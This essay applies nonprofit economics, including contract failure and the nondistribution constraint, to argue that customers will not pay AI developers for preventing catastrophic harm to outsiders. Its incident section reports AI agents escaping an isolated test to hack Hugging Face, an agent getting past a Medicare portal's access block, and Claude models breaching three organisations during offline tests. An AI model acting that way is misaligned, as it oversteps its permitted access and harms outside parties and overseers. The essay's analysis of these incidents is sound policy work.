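# Who pays for AI safety when the harm falls on outsiders: an argument against expecting nonprofit AI developers to win in the market

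## What does a nonprofit offer its buyers, and what is an externality?

Contract failure theory is the leading economic explanation of why nonprofits survive in competition with ordinary businesses. The law and economics scholar Henry Hansmann set it out in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (*Yale Law Journal*, 1980). He argued that when customers cannot check the quality they are paying for, they have reason to prefer a seller whose managers may not keep the profits, since those managers gain less by cheating.

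Customers can rarely see how carefully a developer trained and tested an artificial intelligence (AI) system, so under this theory a nonprofit developer might seem well placed to win their trust and a share of the market. The argument against expecting this depends on externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price leaves out. If an AI system helped to cause a catastrophe, most of the victims would have bought nothing from its developer. Customers may not pay extra to protect those people, even if they would pay extra to avoid being cheated themselves.

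### How a nonprofit earns trust

Competition disciplines sellers only if buyers can do certain things for themselves. In Hansmann's 1980 account, buyers must be able, without undue cost or effort, to:

1. compare the products and prices of different sellers with reasonable accuracy before they buy;
2. reach a clear agreement with the chosen seller about what it will supply and at what price; and
3. find out afterwards whether the seller kept the agreement, and obtain redress if it did not.

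When buyers can use ordinary contracts to make sure they get what they pay for, a seller who skimps loses business to one who doesn't. Hansmann calls the situation where buyers can't do this "contract failure."

A woman choosing a nursing home for her father, who has dementia, can compare the rooms and the fees but not how the staff treat residents at night. No contract could spell out how patiently an aide should help him eat, and her father cannot tell her how he is treated. Hansmann (1981) observed in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* that nursing-home patients are often too feeble or ill to judge their own care competently. A refund would not undo any neglect she did discover.

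Suppose a home can save $300 a month per resident by cutting its night staff, and a resident's daughter would value the resulting harm to him at $1,000. She would pay the $300 to prevent it, but she cannot tell whether an extra $300 on the bill pays for a night aide or goes to the owner. A home that cuts its night staff can charge less without looking any worse to her, so careful homes lose residents or stop being careful.

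The law bars a nonprofit home from distributing its profits to the people who control it, such as directors, officers or members. Hansmann called this the nondistribution constraint. The home may still make a profit, as long as it keeps the money and uses it for the purposes for which it was founded, and it may pay its managers reasonable salaries. But it cannot issue shares that give their owners both a claim on the profits and a say in control, which is a real disadvantage in any business that needs a lot of capital.

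If the manager of a nonprofit home cuts the night staff, the $300 she saves stays inside the home. She cannot pay it to herself as a dividend, and she has no shareholders to please, so she has less reason to make the cut. This gives the daughter choosing a home some reason to pick this one, even if she knows nothing else about it. Hansmann described the effect as making the producer a fiduciary for its purchasers, meaning that it has a duty to act in their interest.

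The protection is partial. A nonprofit manager can still be lazy, draw the highest salary that counts as reasonable, or cut night staff to pay for a new wing that will carry her name. Hansmann claimed only that the constraint leaves managers with less opportunity and less incentive to divert money than the owners of a for-profit firm would have.

Hansmann used the word patron for whoever ultimately supplies a nonprofit's income. The patrons of a donative nonprofit, such as the American Red Cross, are its donors, while those of a commercial nonprofit, such as many nursing homes and hospitals, are its customers. He applied the same reasoning to donors, who also pay for something they cannot check, whether relief for distant strangers or a public good such as medical research. For AI the commercial type matters most, because a developer competing in the market gets most of its income from customers.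 Hansmann also distinguished nonprofits controlled by their patrons, such as social clubs, from those that are not, such as most hospitals. A nonprofit AI developer whose board chose its own successors would belong to the second group. Its customers would have no vote and would depend on the nondistribution constraint for any assurance.

Contract failure does not account for every successful nonprofit. Hwang and Lund, in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that nonprofit foundations and trusts control the brewer Carlsberg, the chocolate maker Hershey and the furniture chain IKEA, although buyers can judge the quality of these companies' products themselves. They also doubt that the theory still explains nonprofit colleges, now that parents can learn from published rankings much of what Hansmann thought they could not know. Their own explanation is that a shared purpose can partly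 replace shareholders in keeping managers honest and staff motivated.

Even if customers give a nonprofit AI developer no advantage, it might survive for other reasons, so an argument about contract failure alone can't show that it would fail. The examples of foundation-owned businesses are weaker support for the idea that the nonprofit form attracts buyers. Few people choose a beer for the legal status of the brewery's owner, and most of these businesses are ordinary companies owned by a foundation.

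### Harm to people outside the sale

Suppose now that the same nursing home burns its clinical waste in the yard, because proper disposal would cost $300 a month per resident. The wind carries the smoke away from the home and over a nearby street, where it does $1,000 worth of harm per resident per month to the people who live there. The daughter's contract has not failed in any way. Her father receives exactly the care that she is paying for. The neighbours bear a cost of the home's business, though they never dealt with the home, and the price of a bed does not include it. That is an externality. (Externalities can also be benefits, as when a home trains nurses who later work elsewhere.)

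The sums of money are the same as in the case of the night staff, but they fall on different people. Write *c* for the cost of preventing a harm, *b* for the part of the harm that falls on the buyer or on the person she is buying for, and *h* for the part that falls on outsiders, meaning people who are neither buyer nor seller. Prevention is worth its cost to everyone taken together when

*c* < *b* + *h*.

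A well-informed buyer who considers only her own side of the bargain will pay for prevention when

*c* < *b*.

With the night staff, *c* is $300, *b* is $1,000 and *h* is zero. Both conditions hold, and the only obstacle is that the daughter cannot see what she is getting. With the smoke, *c* is still $300, but *b* is zero and *h* is $1,000. Preventing the smoke is just as worthwhile, but she has no reason of her own to pay for it.

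Suppose a county inspector starts publishing two figures for every home, the number of staff on duty at night and the amount of smoke it emits. The staffing figures solve the daughter's problem. She can pay $300 more for a home that employs night aides, and homes that skimp on staff will lose residents. Nonprofit homes will also lose some of their advantage, since buyers who can check for themselves have less need of a nonprofit's assurance. From the smoke readings, she learns that her father's home pollutes a street where neither of them lives. A cleaner home would cost her $3,600 a year more and look after him no better. Some people would pay that for the sake of strangers, though how many is an empirical question. But information alone gives her no reason to pay unless she already cares about the neighbours.

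The usual remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it, which economists call internalising the externality. A tax on smoke would do this, as would a court that awarded the neighbours damages. Information helps, because an official cannot tax smoke that nobody has measured, but someone must still impose the tax.

The nondistribution constraint does not protect the neighbours either. The manager of a nonprofit home cannot pocket the $300 she saves by burning the waste, but she can spend it on better meals. On Hansmann's account, she would then be fulfilling her duty, which is to the people who pay for the home's services. She may stop the burning out of decency, or because the founders made protecting the neighbours one of the home's purposes, but neither reason depends on what her customers can verify.

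Many products involve both problems. Poor security in an AI system can expose a customer's own files, which the customer will want to avoid. The same weakness may let an intruder use the system to attack a hospital that has no dealings with the developer. Here *b* and *h* are both above zero, and the buyer's willingness to pay depends on *b*.

### What makes a risk catastrophic

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic loss, caused by misuse of an AI system or loss of control over it. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, but loss of control can happen without one, when the system acts in ways that nobody intended and that its operators fail to stop.

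Developers describe the danger in similar terms. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), its risk factors include "catastrophic or existential risks to society". The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) lists the causes the company had in mind, including cyberattacks, the design of biological weapons, and highly autonomous systems that produce unintended results. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has warned of up to 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive.

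Like the smoke from the nursing home, these harms fall mostly on outsiders. The people killed by a biological weapon would usually not be subscribers to the AI system that helped design it, and in a case of misuse the subscriber may be the attacker. A large enough catastrophe would harm customers too, so *b* is not zero, but for any one customer it is a tiny part of the total harm.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about the risks to everybody else. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a prospectus exists to inform potential investors. But it illustrates the problem well, since the law requires disclosure to parties to the sale, not to outsiders. Chakravorti wants a second prospectus for AI. If it covered risks to the public, outsiders would know more about what they face, but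 customers would have no new reason to pay to protect outsiders.

### The legal form of OpenAI and Anthropic

As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that may pay out profits but whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. That business became OpenAI Group PBC in a 2025 reorganisation, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares and a warrant for more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation reports $167 billion in assets, according to a *New York Times* article of 1 December reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes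 Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). OpenAI Group has not yet sold shares to the public, though its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready to do so in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Anthropic was founded as a public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

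A public benefit corporation does owe something to outsiders, at least formally. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which contains its prospectus, lists three things the company must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The second would cover the neighbours in the nursing-home example. This is wider than the duty to purchasers at the centre of Hansmann's theory. However, the filing does not specify how much weight each consideration should get, and a duty on directors does not change what a customer will pay.

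Hwang and Lund count Anthropic as a "nonprofit enterprise" because a charitable trust controls it, and their definition would also cover OpenAI. Hansmann counts an organisation as a nonprofit only if it may not distribute profits to the people who control it. The trust comes close to qualifying, since its special share carries no economic rights and its trustees have no financial stake. Anthropic itself does not qualify, because it can pay profits to its shareholders, including its seven co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, objects that a special class of share would let OpenAI's Foundation control the board even after selling its whole stake. In both companies a body with a charitable purpose sits above a business that can enrich its investors,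 so their customers do not have the assurance that the daughter gets from a nonprofit nursing home.

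## Why would a safety-minded nonprofit gain no advantage from its customers?

Suppose a developer did give its customers the assurance that OpenAI and Anthropic do not. It is a true nonprofit with no shareholders, and it spends more than its rivals on preventing catastrophes. The sceptical argument is that customers would still not reward it for that spending. In steps:

1. If an AI system helps to cause a catastrophe, most of the harm will fall on people who are not the developer's customers. (Empirical)
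2. Customers will pay little to prevent harm to other people. (Empirical)
3. The precautions that prevent catastrophes do little to make the product better for the customer. (Empirical)
4. Nonprofit status attracts customers only by assuring them of a quality that they would pay for if they could check it. (Theoretical)
5. So customers will give a nonprofit little or no advantage for preventing catastrophes. (Follows from 1 to 4)
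6. The precautions cost money, time or capability, and customers tend to choose the more capable system. (Empirical)
7. Nobody else, such as donors, staff, courts or governments, makes up the loss. (Empirical)
8. So a nonprofit that takes the precautions should not expect to win in the market. (Follows from 5 to 7)

The claim about what attracts customers to a nonprofit comes from contract failure theory. Any of the argument's empirical steps could be false, and they depend on vague words such as "most" and "little". Even if only a thousandth of the harm fell on customers, they might still pay to prevent it if the total harm were large enough.

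### Who has come close to making the argument

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument, though most of its parts are in print. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, came closest on the part about customers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that a company that develops AI responsibly spends more money and may lose some of its lead over rivals, and may never make up for this through higher sales or fewer lawsuits. Buyers cannot adjust what they pay for safety they cannot judge, and safety failures also injure people who bought nothing. Their example was a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. They expected companies to spend too little on preventing this kind of harm.

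Askell and colleagues wrote about companies in general and mostly assumed that companies care only about profit, which they called a worst case and did not find plausible. As a remedy, they proposed that developers cooperate rather than change their legal form.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, makes the same point about third parties, using the example of an AI system that creates intimate images of people without their consent. It adds that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

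Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit*, which advises people starting projects to help AI go well on which legal form to choose, argues that for-profits earn money only from users who can pay, and only for excludable goods, which a seller can withhold from anyone who doesn't pay. A developer can't limit protection from a catastrophe to its own customers. If its precautions prevent an engineered pandemic, its rivals' customers are just as safe. The argument applies equally to a nonprofit that lives on sales.

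Legal scholars, who have written the most about nonprofit AI developers, trace the developers' disadvantage to capital and talent rather than to customers. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, described AI safety as "one giant negative externality". They doubted that developers under nonprofit control could keep their promises while for-profit rivals raced ahead, because for-profit companies can raise more capital and lure away engineers. Jones (2025), in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, writes that in OpenAI's early years, people who might have donated to the charity invested in its for-profit competitors instead. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, also says that putting the mission first makes capital more expensive and loses talent. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes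 the pressure on such companies to their unusual dependence on scarce staff and on the resources of the largest technology firms.

These accounts are compatible with the argument about customers, and a nonprofit is worse off if both hold than if only one does. If its customers paid extra, it could use the money to cover more expensive capital and higher salaries. If they won't, it has to find the money elsewhere.

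### Why a selfish founder might start a nonprofit

In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) asked why someone who wants money would found an organisation that is barred from paying her its profits. They modelled Hansmann's idea with one change. Hansmann stressed that buyers often cannot judge the quality they get, whereas in the model buyers may see the quality but cannot prove in court that it fell short. For example, a family may know that a nursing home sedates its residents to keep them quiet, but have no clause in the contract to sue on.

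The founder first decides whether her firm will be for-profit or nonprofit. She then sells one unit of a service, collects the price *P*, and promises a quality *q* that no court can verify. Only after she has the money does she choose *q*, which costs her *c*(*q*) to produce. If she lets quality fall short of a benchmark level *q*\*, she also bears a cost that is not money, equal to *b* for each unit of the shortfall. This might be damage to her reputation, or her own discomfort at letting buyers down. (In the nursing-home sums *b* stood for the buyer's part of the harm; here it belongs to the founder.)

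A for-profit founder keeps *P* − *c*(*q*) as income. A nonprofit founder has to spend it inside the organisation on perquisites such as better offices, free meals and longer holidays. Each dollar of perquisites is worth only *d* < 1 to her, because with cash she could have bought the same things or something she liked better.

By the time she chooses quality, she already has the buyer's money. She therefore cuts quality for as long as the saving is worth more to her than the non-cash cost. Write *c*′(*q*) for the money that she saves by cutting one more unit. The for-profit founder stops cutting where

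*c*′(*q*) = *b*,

and the nonprofit founder stops where

*d* · *c*′(*q*) = *b*.

A saved dollar is worth less to the nonprofit founder, so she stops cutting quality sooner, provided that each extra unit of quality costs more than the one before it. The quality she delivers, *q_n*, is therefore higher than the for-profit founder's, *q_f*.

Buyers can work this out too. They will pay

*P* = *z* − *m*(*q*\* − *q̂*),

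where *z* is the value to them of a service of quality *q*\*, *q̂* is the quality they expect to get, and *m* is how much they mind each unit of shortfall. They expect *q_n* from a nonprofit and *q_f* from a for-profit, so they pay the nonprofit *m*(*q_n* − *q_f*) more. This is the price premium that the form earns.

A founder who cares only about her own payoff will choose nonprofit status if

(*b* + *m*)(*q_n* − *q_f*) − (*c*(*q_n*) − *c*(*q_f*)) > (1 − *d*)(*z* − *m*(*q*\* − *q_n*) − *c*(*q_n*)).

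The left side is the entrepreneur's gain from committing to better quality. She gets a higher price and bears less of the non-cash cost, but spends more on production. The right side is her loss from taking the surplus as perquisites rather than cash. She does better with the nonprofit form when the gain exceeds the loss.

Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that founders choose nonprofit status when *m*, the degree to which buyers mind hidden shortfalls, is above a threshold. (Their formal proposition has the two directions reversed, but their explanation makes clear which they meant.) This conclusion fits the fact that nonprofits are common in child care and almost unknown in car manufacturing. They also concluded that profitability works against nonprofit status, because a founder with a large surplus gives up more by taking it as perquisites. They thought a very profitable firm unlikely to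 be a nonprofit, which is a bad sign for nonprofits in an industry whose founders hope for enormous profits.

### What changes when the harm falls on outsiders

In the model, nonprofits have an advantage only through *m*, the buyers' dislike of hidden shortfalls. Suppose a developer secretly skips a month of testing whether a new AI system would help someone make a biological weapon. A firm that uses the system to process invoices loses nothing that it will notice.

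To allow for this, let *m* be the whole harm from each unit of shortfall, and let *s* be the share of it that buyers bear or care about. The price becomes

*P* = *z* − *sm*(*q*\* − *q̂*).

When *s* is 1, this is the original model. When *s* is 0, buyers pay *z* whatever quality they expect, and they pay a nonprofit exactly what they pay anyone else. The condition for choosing nonprofit status shrinks to

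*b*(*q_n* − *q_f*) − (*c*(*q_n*) − *c*(*q_f*)) > (1 − *d*)(*z* − *c*(*q_n*)),

and it can never hold for a firm that makes a surplus. The right side is then positive. The left side is negative, because *q_f* is the quality that best balances the founder's savings against her non-cash costs, and any move away from it leaves her worse off. The size of the harm to outsiders does not appear anywhere in the condition.

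In an example with invented numbers, a service is worth 100 to its buyer and costs 60 to provide. The founder can make hidden cuts that save 10 and do 20 of harm. The cuts also take effort equivalent to 7, which represents the non-cash cost in the model. A nonprofit founder values each unit of surplus at 0.6.

The nonprofit founder does not make the cuts, because a saving of 10 is worth only 6 to her and the effort costs 7. The saving is worth the full 10 to the for-profit founder, so she makes them. Buyers who would bear the harm foresee this and will pay her only 80, but they pay the full 100 if the harm falls on outsiders.

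| | Nonprofit | For-profit, buyers bear the harm | For-profit, outsiders bear the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Cost of providing the service | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Surplus | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 24 | 30 | 50 |
| Effort of making the cuts | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| **Founder's payoff** | **24** | **23** | **43** |
| Harm done | 0 | 20 | 20 |

When buyers bear all the harm, a selfish founder does slightly better as a nonprofit, with a payoff of 24 rather than 23. If the harm falls on outsiders instead, she does much better as a for-profit, with 43 rather than 24. The safety cuts are equally wasteful in both cases, since they save 10 and do 20 of harm, but buyers take 20 off the price only when they bear the harm themselves.

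### How much of the harm would customers have to count?

Real cases fall between these two, so the size of the share *s* matters. It can be above zero because some of the harm may fall on the buyer herself and because she may be willing to pay something to spare other people. If she bore 5% of the harm and valued strangers' losses at ten cents on the dollar, *s* would be 0.05 plus a tenth of 0.95, or about 0.15.

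In the example, hidden cuts let the for-profit charge 10 less than the nonprofit while making the same surplus. Its buyers expect to lose 20*s*, so the nonprofit offers them a better deal only when 20*s* is more than 10, or *s* is more than 0.5. As in the nursing home, a buyer pays for prevention only if it costs less than her own share of the harm.

The founder gets 43 − 20*s* from a for-profit and 24 from a nonprofit, so she chooses the nonprofit form only when *s* exceeds 0.95. When *s* is between 0.5 and 0.95, a nonprofit could give customers a better deal, but nobody who was in it for the money would start one. At 0.7, for instance, she would get 29 from a for-profit, compared with 24 from a nonprofit.

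These thresholds depend on the numbers chosen. If the service were worth 80 to buyers instead of 100, the founder would have less surplus to lose on perquisites and would choose the nonprofit form once *s* passed 0.55. If it were worth more than 102.5, she would choose the for-profit form even when buyers bore all the harm. The buyers' threshold would also change if competition drove prices down until neither founder gained anything. The for-profit founder would still have to recover her 7 of effort, so she would charge 57 against the nonprofit's 60, and buyers would prefer the nonprofit once *s* passed 0.15.

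A more serious objection is that catastrophes are large. If both firms earn the same surplus, the nonprofit offers a better deal when *s* exceeds the cost of prevention divided by the harm prevented. Raising the harm from 20 to 2,000 lowers that threshold from 0.5 to 0.005. On this view, customers have good reason to pay to prevent a catastrophe even if they would bear only a small share of the harm.

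This reply fails for the ordinary customer because the size of a catastrophe doesn't make up for how widely its harm is spread. The *s* that governs a purchase is only the share of the harm that the particular buyer counts as her own. If a precaution protects a million people equally and a buyer is one of them, her share is one millionth. She would pay for it on her own account only if it prevented harm worth a million times what it added to her bill. She also gets the protection if other customers pay and she doesn't, so she has reason to free ride. Large buyers have larger shares, and a government that counted the losses of all its citizens would have a far larger one.

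Even a share of 1, where all the harm falls on customers, may not give a developer enough reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the harm falls on the provider's direct customer. The provider may still invest too little, because it bargains with the agencies over its fee and keeps only part of the gain from a safer system. The paper covers everyday errors like this one and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. But a provider that can be underpaid for safety its own customers want is unlikely to be paid better for safety that mostly benefits outsiders.

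### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who doubt that nonprofits can make AI safer might mean any of three things, and the altered model supports only two of them.

"No advantage" might mean that customers will pay no premium to a nonprofit. In the model, this is exactly true when *s* is 0. When *s* is above 0, the premium in the example is 20*s*, which doesn't cover the extra 10 that the nonprofit spends by not making the cuts if *s* is below 0.5. Step 5 of the argument is therefore worded "little or no advantage", which is all the argument requires.

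They might mean that a selfish founder has no reason to choose the nonprofit form. The model supports this, and the same is true of some unselfish founders. Suppose the founder is so reluctant to endanger strangers that making the cuts would be as bad for her as losing 11, instead of 7. She won't make them under either form, and she gets 40 as a for-profit but 24 as a nonprofit. When customers don't care about outsiders, a well-meaning founder does better to stay for-profit and not make the cuts. Choosing the nonprofit form as a promise not to make them only loses her money, unless someone else values the promise. Donors and employees might, and Glaeser and Shleifer expected both to prefer nonprofits for this kind of reason. She might also want to bind her successors, which the model leaves out.

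In the model, a nonprofit developer behaves more safely than a for-profit one even though customers don't reward it for doing so. The rules that determine quality, *c*′(*q*) = *b* and *d* · *c*′(*q*) = *b*, contain neither *m* nor *s*. The nonprofit in the example refuses to make the cuts whether the harm would fall on its customers or on strangers. When it would fall on strangers, the refusal leaves them 20 better off.

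Some of those who favour nonprofit AI developers rely on the claim that the nonprofit form changes conduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), by the legal scholars Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur, argues that the nondistribution constraint supports long-term, mission-driven governance under financial pressure. Objecting that customers will not pay for such governance would not answer this argument, although it would bear on whether the organisation could survive. There is evidence that the form does change conduct in other industries, and Warren's *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives* collects some of it from hospitals and credit unions.

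Even within the model, nonprofit status affects conduct only under certain conditions. In the example, the burden of making the cuts must be between 6 and 10 for the founder. Below 6 both founders make them, and above 10 neither does. The nonprofit founder must also value surplus much less than cash. If she loved research, she might value a dollar of new computing equipment at 90 cents in cash. She would then make the cuts, because the saving would be worth 9 to her and the burden is only 7, and she would spend the money on a more capable system. The burden may also depend on who gets hurt. If part of the 7 was fear of losing her customers' good opinion, it would shrink when the victims were strangers. If it fell to 5, the nonprofit founder would make the cuts too.

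## Who bears the harm, and how much of it comes back to the developer?

The sceptical argument starts from the claim that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not the developer's customers. The share of the harm that the buyer bears or cares about, *s*, varies between AI harms. It is close to 1 when a system gives an accountant wrong figures and she loses the client as a result. When a system helps a swindler pose as a pensioner's grandson, *s* is close to 0, because the swindler is the buyer and the product did what he wanted.

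Even when *s* is low, courts, insurers and regulators can make the developer pay part of the cost. A developer that expects this will either take more care or charge more.

### Which harms reach the buyer

| Harm | Who bears most of it | What the buyer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and faulty code | The buyer, and sometimes the buyer's clients | Money, time, reputation |
| Leaks of the buyer's data | The buyer, and anyone whose records the buyer holds | Secrets, trust, legal costs |
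| Dangerous advice to a user | The user, who may have a free account | Little, unless the buyer is the user |
| Fraud and fake intimate images | The person deceived or depicted | Nothing; the buyer may be the culprit |
| Break-ins to computer systems | The systems' owners and the people who depend on them | Usually nothing |
| Biological weapons | Everyone, buyers included | A tiny part of the total |
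| Loss of control | Everyone, buyers included | A tiny part of the total |

A buyer harmed by wrong answers or data leaks can change supplier or sue under her contract. Harm to users is a mixed case, since many chatbot users pay nothing. It has also produced a lot of litigation. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight suits from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October. The states claim that ChatGPT harms children, gives adults dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

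When the user is the attacker, the victims are not parties to the sale. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions British Columbia's suit over a mass school shooting, which alleges that the shooter's violent activity showed up on ChatGPT and that OpenAI failed to report it. Some of the victims may have used ChatGPT too, but that did not protect them.

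Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat harm to outsiders as a market failure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They write that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to its source. The harm from wrong figures on an invoice is concentrated, prompt and easy to trace. But a woman who loses her savings to a scam that used a cloned voice may never learn which system produced it. An engineered pandemic could have victims in every country, the first deaths could come months after the misuse, and there could be no way to tell whose system had helped. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how much of the harm from AI falls on third parties.

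### Three incidents from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an isolated test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to a legal complaint described in Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026). The harm fell on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing its own models, one of which it had not released, so there was no customer it could have charged for preventing the attack.

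Hugging Face was left with the cost. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to build better defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Delangue told CNN that he did not intend to sue, and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long case against a leading AI developer, according to a Russian account of the interview (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026).

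Infobae reports that OpenAI later tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face, but the talks failed. The investment would have bought OpenAI a stake, so it would not have been compensation, and no payment of damages has come to light. In September the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, so the attack does not seem to have ruined the company.

The Australian case began in June, when an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. A statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer, blocked its access to some information, and the agent got in anyway. OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company has found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made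 the incident public in September, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached personal information.

Here too the published accounts mention no customer, and the agent was doing research for OpenAI. The victim was the Australian government. Taxpayers there are paying for a taskforce, a forensic investigation with help from Australia's signals intelligence agency, and the transfer of the portal's data to a newer platform. Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government. Australia plans an AI safety law for 2027, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

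After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security exercises that should have had no internet connection, as Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports. Two of the organisations did not know until Anthropic told them, and at the end of July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Harmful software from one of the tests also reached 15 real systems, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*.

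Again there was no customer. An outside firm helped run the tests, but Anthropic says it is handling the remedy as if it were solely responsible. If Anthropic has paid for the repairs, it has taken on some of the outsiders' costs without a court case. It has not named the affected organisations, so the public cannot check whether it has paid.

These three incidents show only who bears the harm from small accidents that involve no buyer. None of the accounts reports an injury, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare incident "relatively minor". All three happened while developers were testing or using their own systems, so no buyer had a stake in the outcome. If a company bought an agent that broke into a supplier's network, the company would at least have to deal with an angry supplier.

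OpenAI has since committed $1 billion to protecting outsiders, in the form of subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support for water utilities, electric grid operators, community banks and other essential services, according to Reuters' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. This is worth something to organisations that might be attacked. However, the $1 billion is the value put on OpenAI's own products and help, which may cost it much less to provide, and the programme may also win it customers.

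### How damages would change the price

Tort law lets an injured person sue someone they have no contract with. Under a negligence rule, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was.

Either rule can do some of the work that customers won't do. In the invented example, the hidden cuts save 10, take effort equivalent to 7 and do 20 of harm to outsiders. Suppose the courts make the developer pay a share *r* of that harm. The for-profit founder now gains

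10 − 7 − 20*r*

from the cuts, and she stops making them once *r* passes 0.15. If competition has driven prices down to cost, a developer that still makes the cuts has to charge 57 + 20*r*, while a careful one charges 60. Customers who never think about the victims will then choose the careful developer as soon as *r* is above 0.15, simply because it is cheaper. In the price, a share of harm that the law returns to the developer has the same effect as a share that buyers care about.

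Legal liability weakens the sceptical argument, because customers need not care about outsiders if the law has already put the outsiders' losses into the price. But it does little to favour nonprofits, because damages reward careful developers whatever their legal form. With *r* at 0.2, the for-profit founder is just as careful as the nonprofit one and earns 40, compared with the nonprofit founder's 24.

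Courts can also make the buyer pay. Several parties may share responsibility for a harm, including the model's developer, the company that built a product on it and the company that uses the product. If a hospital has to compensate people injured by its AI system, it has a reason to pay for a safer one, even if none of the injured are its own patients. This liability raises *s* even though the harm still falls on outsiders.

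The size of *r* depends on what happens between the injury and the payment. If half of all victims find out what happened, half of those sue, and half of those win full damages, *r* is 0.125. At that value, the founder in the example would still make the cuts. The incidents of 2026 suggest that these fractions can be small. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's tests did not know they were victims, and Hugging Face knew but chose not to sue.

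Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI instead, although to its knowledge nobody had hacked it. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that somebody had to act after Hugging Face indicated it would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST bases its right to sue on the work and resources it had to divert to the incident. In the complaint, it objects to OpenAI's "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to other people's computers. An injunction could force OpenAI to spend more on precautions but would not repay Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit is without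 merit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its practices are a public nuisance and violate the state's unfair competition law. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026).

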